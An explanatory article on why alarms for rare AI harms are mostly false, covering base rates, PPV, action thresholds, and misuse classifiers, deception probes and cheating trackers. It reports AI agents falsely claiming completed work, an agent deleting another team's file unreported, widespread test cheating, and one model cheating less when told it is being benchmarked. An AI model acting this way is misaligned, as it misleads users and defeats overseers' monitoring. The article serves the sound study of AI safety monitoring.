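# Why warnings of rare AI catastrophes are mostly false alarms, and where to set the triggers

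## Why are most alarms false when the event is rare?

An indicator is any measurement that people use as a warning of a harmful event or a dangerous state, such as a smoke detector's reading or a blood test result. In AI safety, the usual indicators are flags from a misuse classifier (a program that marks conversations with an AI model that look harmful), scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and counts of incidents. Each gives an alarm when its value passes a set level.

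People set up these indicators partly to catch catastrophes that are very unlikely in any one conversation or week, though how unlikely is disputed. If an indicator catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, but the event occurs in just 1 case out of 10,000, about 101 of every 102 alarms are false, because harmless cases far outnumber true ones.

### One table of counts

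Suppose a misuse classifier reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. It flags 99 of the harmful ones and 9,999 (1%) of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, whatever the indicator shows. Here it is 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. For an event that could happen at any time, such as an earthquake, the base rate is the chance that it happens in a given period.

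Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the indicator itself, and each is calculated from a single column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the indicator fires, 99 out of 100, or 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99%.

Someone who has just received an alarm needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are true. In the top row, that is 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. Machine-learning researchers call this precision. The flag rate is the share of all cases in which the indicator fires, here 10,098 out of 1,000,000, or about 1.01%.

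Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 99 true alarms as their numerator. Sensitivity divides them by the 100 events, which gives 99%, while PPV divides them by all 10,098 alarms, which gives about 1%. PPV is low because there are so many more non-events than events that even a 1% false alarm rate produces 9,999 false alarms.

PPV also depends on how common the event is, even if the indicator stays the same. If 1 conversation in 10 were harmful, the same classifier would produce 99,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be true. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99% would be true. A developer who relies on such a test set will overestimate the classifier's precision in ordinary use by a factor of about a hundred.

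Warnings about this mistake in practical testing go back at least to the mid-1950s, according to *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Matthews, 2025). The classic paper is *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955). Psychologists at the time used test scores and lists of signs to help decide how to classify and treat patients. Meehl and Rosen observed that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, and *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later took up this observation in an experiment. The problem was worst for rare outcomes. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives suicide as the example and reports Meehl and Rosen's argument that predicting it from fallible data was a major source of clinical error.

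Meehl and Rosen proposed that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most published tests, because base rates were "virtually never reported". The classifier in the table falls far short of this standard. It makes 10,000 errors in a million conversations, while a program that never flagged anything would make 100, all of them missed cases. But the standard counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm, the classifier may be well worth having.

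### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

The same result follows for any numbers from a short derivation. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. PPV is the probability of the event given an alarm, and by the definition of conditional probability

PPV = P(event and alarm) / P(alarm).

The event occurs with probability b, and the indicator then fires with probability s, so the numerator is b × s. An alarm can arise in two ways: from a true case, with probability b × s, or from a harmless case, with probability (1 − b) × f. Adding these gives the denominator, and

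PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

This is Bayes' theorem for a yes-or-no event and a yes-or-no alarm. With b = 0.0001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000099 and the denominator 0.010098, which gives 0.98%, as in the table.

PPV is roughly b / f when b is tiny, s is close to 1, and false alarms far outnumber true ones. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, call this the "quick-and-clean" shortcut and apply it to an HIV test with a base rate of 0.2%, a sensitivity of 99%, and a false-positive rate of 2%. The shortcut gives 10%, and the full formula gives 9%.

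Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives the odds that an alarm is true. The long denominator cancels, and what remains is

PPV / (1 − PPV) = b / (1 − b) × s / f.

The odds after the alarm equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. (Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1 in 5.) For the classifier, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The product is 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so there is one true alarm for every 101 false ones.

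Unlike PPV, the odds form separates the base rate, which sets the prior odds, from the quality of the indicator, which sets the likelihood ratio. An alarm can therefore be strong evidence and still probably be false. Matthews gives the example of breast-cancer screening with a base rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Only about 4% of positive results are genuine, but the likelihood ratio is 8.5, so a positive result raises the odds of cancer almost ninefold. In the classifier's case, an alarm raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102, which is a good reason to review the conversation but not to assume that its author meant harm.

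Likelihood ratios also multiply when another test follows the first, provided the tests do not tend to make the same mistakes. Two-stage screening relies on this, using a cheap test first and then a more exact one.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Half of all alarms are true when the odds after an alarm are 1 to 1. Setting the right-hand side of the odds form to 1 and solving for f gives

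f = s × b / (1 − b).

Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, and for a rare event 1 − b is almost 1, so the false-positive rate must be about the base rate or lower for alarms to be at least as likely to be true as false. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the classifier can falsely flag at most about 1 in 10,000 harmless cases, a hundredth of the false-positive rate of the classifier above.

The table below gives PPV for an indicator with a sensitivity of 99%.

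| Base rate | False-positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 50% entries lie on the diagonal, where the base rate equals the false-positive rate. Below it, an event ten times rarer needs a false-positive rate ten times lower to keep PPV the same. Raising sensitivity can improve PPV much less. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, raising sensitivity from 50% to 100% increases PPV from 0.5% to about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% then increases PPV to 9%.

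Matthews uses the matching condition to explain why the search for precursors of major earthquakes was unlikely to succeed from the start. Suppose a precursor appeared before every major earthquake. The chance of such an earthquake striking a given city in a given week is far below 1%, so the precursor's false-positive rate would have to be even lower for most alerts to be true, and nothing known about rock under stress makes that plausible. If a city has one major earthquake in a century, the precursor would give one true alert, and for most alerts to be true it could not give a single false one in the other 5,200 or so weeks.

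Matthews also passes on a rule of thumb from the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng for when nobody has exact figures. If the base rate is lower than both the false-positive rate and the share of true cases that the test misses, a positive result is more likely wrong than right. A rough idea of the test's error rates is often enough to see that this condition holds.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the same argument to programs that scan a network's logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, that might write 1,000,000 log records a day and face two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000.

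A detector that catches every intrusion and flags 1 harmless event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day at this site, and two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still true. If it catches every intrusion but flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day against two true ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

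He then compared this requirement with published trials of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which at his imagined site would mean that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms were true. A few came close to the target, but Axelsson left open whether they would do as well in the field. He acknowledged that his base rate was also an assumption, because he found it hard to get figures for real intrusion attempts. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. With ten times as many intrusions and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, PPV would still be only about 17%.

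### A ceiling from the flag rate

Sensitivity and false-positive rate are often unknown, above all for events that have hardly ever happened. An operator can nearly always count how often an indicator fires, and that count alone puts a limit on PPV. The derivation began with

PPV = P(event and alarm) / P(alarm).

Cases with both the event and an alarm cannot outnumber cases with the event. Replacing the numerator with the base rate can therefore only make the fraction larger, which gives

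PPV ≤ base rate / flag rate.

If an event occurs in 1 case out of 10,000 and an indicator flags 1% of cases, at most 1% of its alarms can be true, even if it catches every event. If the event occurs in 1 case out of 1,000,000 and the indicator flags 5% of cases, at most 1 alarm in 50,000 is true.

The ceiling on PPV can be close to the true value, as in a breast-cancer example from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 103 test positive, so PPV is at most 10 / 103, or 9.7%. The actual figure is 8 / 103, or 7.8%, because the test misses two of the ten cancers. In general, PPV equals the ceiling times the indicator's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it catches.

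Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the base rate. If reviewers check a random sample of alarms and find that 2% are true, and the indicator flags 0.5% of cases, then the event occurs in at least 0.01% of cases, or 1 in 10,000. There may be many more events among the cases that set off no alarm.

### Repeated checks

Few indicators run only once. A monitor that takes a reading every week gets 52 chances a year to raise a false alarm, and small chances add up. If each harmless week has probability f of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the probability of getting through n weeks without one is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

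1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 52, a weekly check has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Over five years the chance is 93%. At the same false-positive rate, the chance in one year is 97% for a daily check and more than 99% for ten independent indicators checked weekly. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, a single weekly check needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

If false alarms aren't independent from week to week, such as when the same harmless cause trips the indicator several weeks in a row, they bunch together and more years pass without any. The average is still about one false alarm every two years for a weekly check with a 1% false alarm rate.

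The base rate is lower for shorter periods. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year has a chance of about 1 in 520,000 per week. If the indicator catches 99% of such events in the week they occur and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other weeks, only about 1 weekly alarm in 5,300 is true. Checking more often may give earlier warning, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm without making the event more likely.

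The same effect appears whenever someone changes what counts as a case. Axelsson made each case a block of ten log records, and he listed the choice of unit among the problems he had left unsolved, because a different block would have given different rates. With a misuse classifier, the unit could be a message, a conversation or an account. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent from message to message. An innocent user who sends 500 messages then has a 99% chance of at least one false flag. If one flag is enough to suspend an account, the false-positive rate for such users is 99%, even though the developer can truthfully report a rate of 1%. A base rate and a false-positive rate can be combined only when they refer to the same unit.

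### How people misjudge alarms

In psychology, base-rate neglect is the habit of judging a case by the specific evidence about it while giving little or no weight to how common the event is. Doctors do this too. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1978 experiment in which Casscells and colleagues questioned 60 people at Harvard Medical School: 20 fourth-year students, 20 house officers and 20 attending physicians. The question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. It asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease, if nothing else is known about them.

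Almost half of the respondents said that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease, and the average answer was 56%. Only 11 gave the right figure, 2%, which assumes that the test catches every real case. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about one in 51 positive results is a real case.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that the wording of such questions caused much of the difficulty. They gave 15 problems, including one on cancer screening, to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Some versions stated everything as probabilities ("the probability of breast cancer is 1%"). Others gave counts, such as 10 out of every 1,000 women having cancer and 8 out of every 10 women with cancer testing positive. Each student solved every problem in two versions,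 a week apart, and wrote down the working. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the working showed a valid way to reach it.

When the problem stated the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate as probabilities, 16% of answers passed. When it stated them as counts, 46% did. A shorter version gave only the total number of alarms and the number of true ones, or the matching probabilities. In that version, 28% of answers passed with probabilities and 50% with counts. Counts produced more passing answers than probabilities in all 15 problems.

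The students' most common wrong method, used in about 14% of all answers, was to calculate only how often the event and the alarm occur together. This takes the base rate into account but leaves out the false alarms. About 6% of answers gave the sensitivity, a confusion that Meehl and Rosen had noticed in their colleagues.

Percentages of a group don't help people the way counts do. In a second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found about as many correct solutions when problems gave one person's probability (66) as when they used statements such as "1% of women" (60). Percentages leave out the sizes of the groups, so the reader has to multiply them back in. Researchers have argued for nearly two decades over why counts help, but *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports general agreement that it helps to show how the groups nest, with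 the true alarms inside all alarms and all alarms inside all cases. Counts help physicians too, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that even with counts, only 46% of physicians' answers about what a positive test meant were right.

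## What do AI safety indicators try to detect, and how often are they wrong?

To calculate a PPV, you have to decide what counts as one case and what event the alarm warns of. AI safety indicators differ on both. A case can be a message, a model or a period of time.

| Indicator | One case | Base rate | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | A message, conversation or account | Share that is harmful | Roughly, for some harms |
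| Capability or deception test | A model | Share of models with the capability or tendency | For some capabilities, in small groups of models |
| Incident count or dashboard | A week, month or year | Chance of the event in that period | Not for catastrophes |

### Base rates for messages, models and months

A developer can estimate the base rate for messages by checking a random sample, but rare harms need a very large one. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains only about ten. Signs of distress are not misuse, but they are similarly hard to detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Among people who used ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania,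 seven times the share among messages. The base rate therefore depends on whether a classifier judges accounts or messages.

Tests of models have far fewer cases, and the base rate can change within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares those two OpenAI models with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. A base rate calculated from models of GPT-5.6 Sol's generation would have been a poor guide to the next generation.

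Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate, but people can count smaller incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts. A language model sorted them by severity and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The site describes the reports as "Reports, not verified events". Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in the same months, so the count doesn't give a failure rate. A rise in reports could mean that agents got worse, that more people used them, or that more people posted about problems.

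Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that doesn't need a true label for every moment. It treats the risks from a system's data, hardware and models as hidden quantities. At each step it predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and revises its estimates of those risks. They prove limits on its false alarms under stated assumptions, but measuring its PPV in the field would still require knowing which alarms were true.

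### What counts as a true alarm?

Suppose developers test 200 models, of which 40 can break into well-defended networks. The test flags 36 of those 40 and 8 of the other 160. Of the 44 alarms, 36 are correct, so the PPV is 82%.

The same 44 alarms can also be treated as warnings of catastrophe. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 capable models goes on to cause a catastrophe and that incapable models never do. The 36 capable models with an alarm would then cause 0.036 catastrophes on average. Dividing by 44 gives 0.08%, so about 1 alarm in 1,200 would correctly warn of a catastrophe.

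| Event the alarm is about | Expected true alarms out of 44 | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 36 | 82% |
| A catastrophe follows, if 1 in 1,000 capable models causes one | 0.036 | 0.08% |
| A catastrophe follows, if 1 in 10 capable models causes one | 3.6 | 8% |

Both catastrophe rates are invented, and people who disagree about the danger of AI would choose very different ones. Even at 1 in 10, a model that sets off the alarm is ten times as likely to have the capability as to cause a catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000, the alarm raises a model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,200. Someone who mistook the 82% chance of the capability for the chance of catastrophe would then overstate the danger a thousandfold.

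An alarm can also be correct for the underlying model but not for the product that customers can reach. For example, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its network test, so its results don't show how the models perform in public use.

Message classifiers need the same kind of decision. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, and first had to decide which messages a moderator should see. Tuzhykov labelled a victim's account of a scam as harmful if the scam was still going on and harmless if it was over. Another moderator could reasonably label these accounts differently and would get a different PPV from the same alarms.

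### Test sets that are half harmful

Researchers often build test sets with about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, because a set with realistic proportions would contain hardly any harm to detect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), for example, contains 1,000 short sequences of actions by an AI agent, in pairs of one ethical and one unethical sequence. The monitor gets only the early steps, which look innocent, and has to predict whether the agent will end up doing something unethical.

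The benchmark's main score is F1, an average of precision and sensitivity that is pulled towards the lower of the two. If half the cases are unethical, a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.667. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B without its reasoning mode, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably flagged everything. If only 8% of cases were unethical, flagging everything would score 0.15.

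The King's College team therefore recalculated precision at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, only 44% of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be true. The table gives their results for some of the monitors they tested, with the Qwen models again in non-reasoning mode.

| Monitor | Unethical cases missed | PPV at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
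| Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |

The team counted a monitor as informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms were true. None met both conditions. Gemma3-27B had one of the highest F1 scores, 0.839, on the balanced set, where half the cases were unethical and 86% of its alarms were true. Its figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, so at the 8% base rate about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

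The 8% figure is doubtful because it estimates the share of user queries that are malicious, while the monitors in the benchmark watch what agents do. The team acknowledged this and used the figure as the closest stand-in they had. If agents acted unethically in 1 out of 10,000 tasks, only about 1 in 1,600 of Gemma3-27B's alarms would be true.

Tuzhykov made the same correction at three base rates for Tuteliq Detect, a message-screening service. The test set had 2,332 artificial messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. On the English ones, the service flagged 84.9% to 94.1% of harmful cases, depending on the category, and at most 4.3% of harmless ones.

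| Category | PPV on the test set | At least, if 10% are harmful | At least, if 5% are harmful | At least, if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 100% | 72.7% | 55.7% | 19.5% |
| Recruiting money mules | 98.2% | 61.8% | 43.4% | 12.8% |
| Social engineering | 95.7% | 49.9% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Romance scams | 100% | 73.3% | 56.5% | 20.0% |
| Gambling harm | 100% | 73.4% | 56.6% | 20.0% |
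| Bullying | 98.1% | 59.9% | 41.4% | 11.9% |

Part of the drop occurs because Tuzhykov calculated the last three columns cautiously, using the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-positive rate that were statistically plausible given the size of the test. With the observed sensitivity and false-positive rates, 18% to 36% of alarms would be true at a 1% base rate in the three categories that had any false alarms.

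The service raised no false alarms in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so a false-positive rate as high as 3.2% could produce that result by luck. GPT-5.4's perfect precision in *PreAct-Bench* is uncertain for the same reason. Even if it raised no false alarms on all 500 ethical sequences, Tuzhykov's method could only show that its false-positive rate is below about 0.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the alarms from a monitor with that rate would be correct. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 38,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

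Tuzhykov designed the harmless messages to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Other features of the study may have made the service look better than it is. Language models wrote all the messages, and sensitivity fell to 68% on a small group from a model that wrote none of the others. A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, paid for the study, and the service's vendor provided free access.

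*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets a monitor's trigger point to keep its false-positive rate, the share of safe outputs that set off an alarm, below a chosen limit. The limits in its experiments range from 5% to 50%. This guarantee doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. If 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe and 5% of safe outputs set off an alarm, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the monitor caught every unsafe output.

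### Measuring very rare conversations

A detector's false alarms can also distort the base rate that people estimate with it. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its figures on sensitive conversations could change materially, because small differences in how it measures such rare events have a large effect on the result. The flag rate, which is the denominator of the PPV formula, is b × s + (1 − b) × f, so when b is small, false alarms can make up much of it.

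Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis and the detector catches 99% of them, but it also flags 0.1% of the others. It flags about 0.11% of all messages, which is eleven times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this by solving for b:

b = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

But the correction is only as good as the estimate of f, the false-positive rate. If f is 0.1% and the analyst believes it is 0.09%, the corrected estimate is about 0.02%, double the harm's true rate of about 0.01%. The same mistake would hardly matter for a harm that occurs in half of all messages.

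OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. The post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many flagged conversations were real emergencies.

Test scores can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI's newer model met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The remaining 8% is not the failure rate ordinary users would see, because OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*).

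### Probes for deception

Some monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a neural network produces internally while it processes text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for detecting strategic deception in 2025, and *PreAct-Bench* includes one that follows their approach. That probe did better than the purpose-built safety classifiers but worse than the best language models given a simple prompt.

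In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report how much deception a probe catches at a fixed false-positive rate. They gave agents built on nine leading models everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example by limiting how often they could search. One agent used up its searches in a mailbox, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted every eligible thread. An AI judge compared such reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. An agent that failed and admitted it did not count as deceptive.

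Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its internal numbers. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it scored a randomly chosen deceptive transcript above a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. But with the trigger set to flag 2% of honest transcripts, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive ones, and with the trigger set to flag 1%, it caught 18.9%.

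Suppose a company runs this probe on 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive.

| False-positive rate | Deceptive transcripts caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |

At the 1% setting, reviewers would read about 10,000 transcripts to find 19 deceptive ones, and the probe would miss the other 81. This stricter setting also has the lower PPV, because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the true ones, which reduces the likelihood ratio from 28 to 19. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all possible trigger points, including many that would flag more transcripts than reviewers could read.

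The experiment was preliminary. For some types of deception, Zhang and colleagues had so few real examples that they added artificial ones. The probe also scores each transcript by its highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word), so longer transcripts have more chances of a false alarm.

### Signs that nearly every model shows

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published test results on how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

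Every model on the list therefore cheated at least some of the time. AISI also caught all five leading models it examined taking forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In a study by the security company Dreadnode, 21 of 22 models cheated (summarised in Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*).

Knowing only that a model has cheated is almost worthless as a warning of catastrophe. If all models cheat, the sign's sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alarm doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. With 21 of 22 models flagged, the probability of catastrophe after an alarm is at most 22/21 times the base rate, an increase of about 5%. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability after an alarm would be at most 1.05 in 1,000.

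How often a model cheats could be a more informative indicator. Only two of the 20 models on Gray Swan's list, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 (50.9%), cheated in more than half of their runs. A trigger set at 50% would flag only those two, so its PPV could be at most ten times the base rate. It would reach that maximum only if every model that goes on to cause a catastrophe cheated in more than half of its runs, and nobody has evidence for that.

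Some evidence links cheating to worse behaviour. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning for settings where more is at stake. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. These reports are a reason to expect a likelihood ratio above 1 for frequent cheating, but they don't show how large it is.

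Measured rates of cheating also depend on who looks for it and how. Earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of a set of successful runs, while the Dreadnode study found it in 37.1% of successful runs. AISI used a language model as a monitor to search for cheating, revised it several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against examples found by hand. It still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

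A low rate can also mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one environment. If they hold up, a model that cheats mainly when it sees no sign of a test could score among the best on a public tracker.

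## At what probability should an alarm trigger action?

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be true, how burdensome the response is, and how much harm the response would prevent. If the response is a small burden and would prevent great harm, it can make sense to act on alarms that are true only 1% of the time.

### The action threshold

Suppose a response costs C, the event causes a loss L, and the response prevents a share e of that loss. If an alarm is true with probability p, ignoring it leads to an average loss of p × L. Responding costs C and leaves an average loss of p × (1 − e) × L. Responding is therefore cheaper on average when

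C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It falls when the response gets cheaper or more effective, and when the possible loss gets larger.

The misuse classifier from the first section gave 10,098 alarms in a million conversations, and 99 of them (0.98%) were true. Suppose a harmful conversation causes an average loss of $10,000. The developer can have a reviewer read each flagged conversation for $5, which prevents half of the loss, or automatically suspend every flagged account, which prevents 80% of the loss but costs $200 per account in lost business, complaints and harm to innocent users.

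| | Read the conversation | Suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per alarm | $5 | $200 |
| Loss prevented per true alarm | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Action threshold | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Cost of responding to all 10,098 alarms | $50,490 | $2,019,600 |
| Loss prevented by the 99 true alarms | $495,000 | $792,000 |

Reading the conversations prevents about $445,000 more in losses than it costs, even though 99% of the alarms are false. Suspending the accounts costs about $1.2 million more than the losses it prevents. The alarms are the same in both columns, so whether an alarm is good enough to act on depends on the action.

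The same rule can be written with the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed event divided by the cost of a false alarm. A false alarm wastes C. Missing an event gives up the e × L that a response would have prevented but saves the C that it would have cost, so a miss costs e × L − C. If R is the cost ratio, the action threshold is

1 / (1 + R),

which is the same as odds of 1 to R. For reading conversations R is 999, and for suspending accounts it is 39. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold for medicine, where a doctor should treat a patient if the expected benefit of treating a sick person exceeds the expected harm of treating a healthy one.

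C should include all the harm a false alarm causes, not just the money spent. For example, people who get many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

### From a threshold to a trigger point

Most indicators produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. The odds form of Bayes' theorem turns the action threshold into a rule for this choice. Responding is worthwhile when the odds after seeing a score exceed 1 to R, which happens when

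likelihood ratio > (odds against the event) / R.

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds against harm are 9,999 to 1. If missing a harmful conversation is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off at any score with a likelihood ratio above about 10. The table shows an invented classifier that scores conversations from 0 to 1.

| Score | Share of harmful conversations | Share of harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
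|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 4.8% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 12% | 4% | 3 | 0.03% |
| Below 0.5 | 8% | 94.9% | 0.08 | 0.0008% |

The trigger belongs at 0.7, because scores just below it have a likelihood ratio of only 3. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch 12 more harmful conversations per million but add about 40,000 false alarms. Only about 0.03% of the added alarms would be true, which is below the action threshold of 0.1%. A developer who looked only at the alarms as a whole could miss this, because 0.18% of all alarms would be true with the trigger at 0.5.

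The same calculation works for a real indicator, Zhang and colleagues' deception probe. Loosening its trigger to flag 2% of honest transcripts instead of 1% raises its sensitivity from 18.9% to 56.8%. The looser setting therefore catches another 37.9% of deceptive transcripts while flagging another 1% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 38. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, the looser setting is better than the strict one when the cost ratio is above 264, and better than no probe when it is above 352. The strict setting is better than no probe only when the cost ratio is above 529, so it is never the best choice at that base rate.

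When an indicator gives a probability instead of a score, the trigger can simply be the action threshold, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is hard to check for rare events. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) tested a method for deciding when there are enough cases to trust a medical risk model at a given threshold. On US records of births and infant deaths, 300,000 births were not enough, even though the model's predictions held up well on later data.

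### When can an indicator change the decision?

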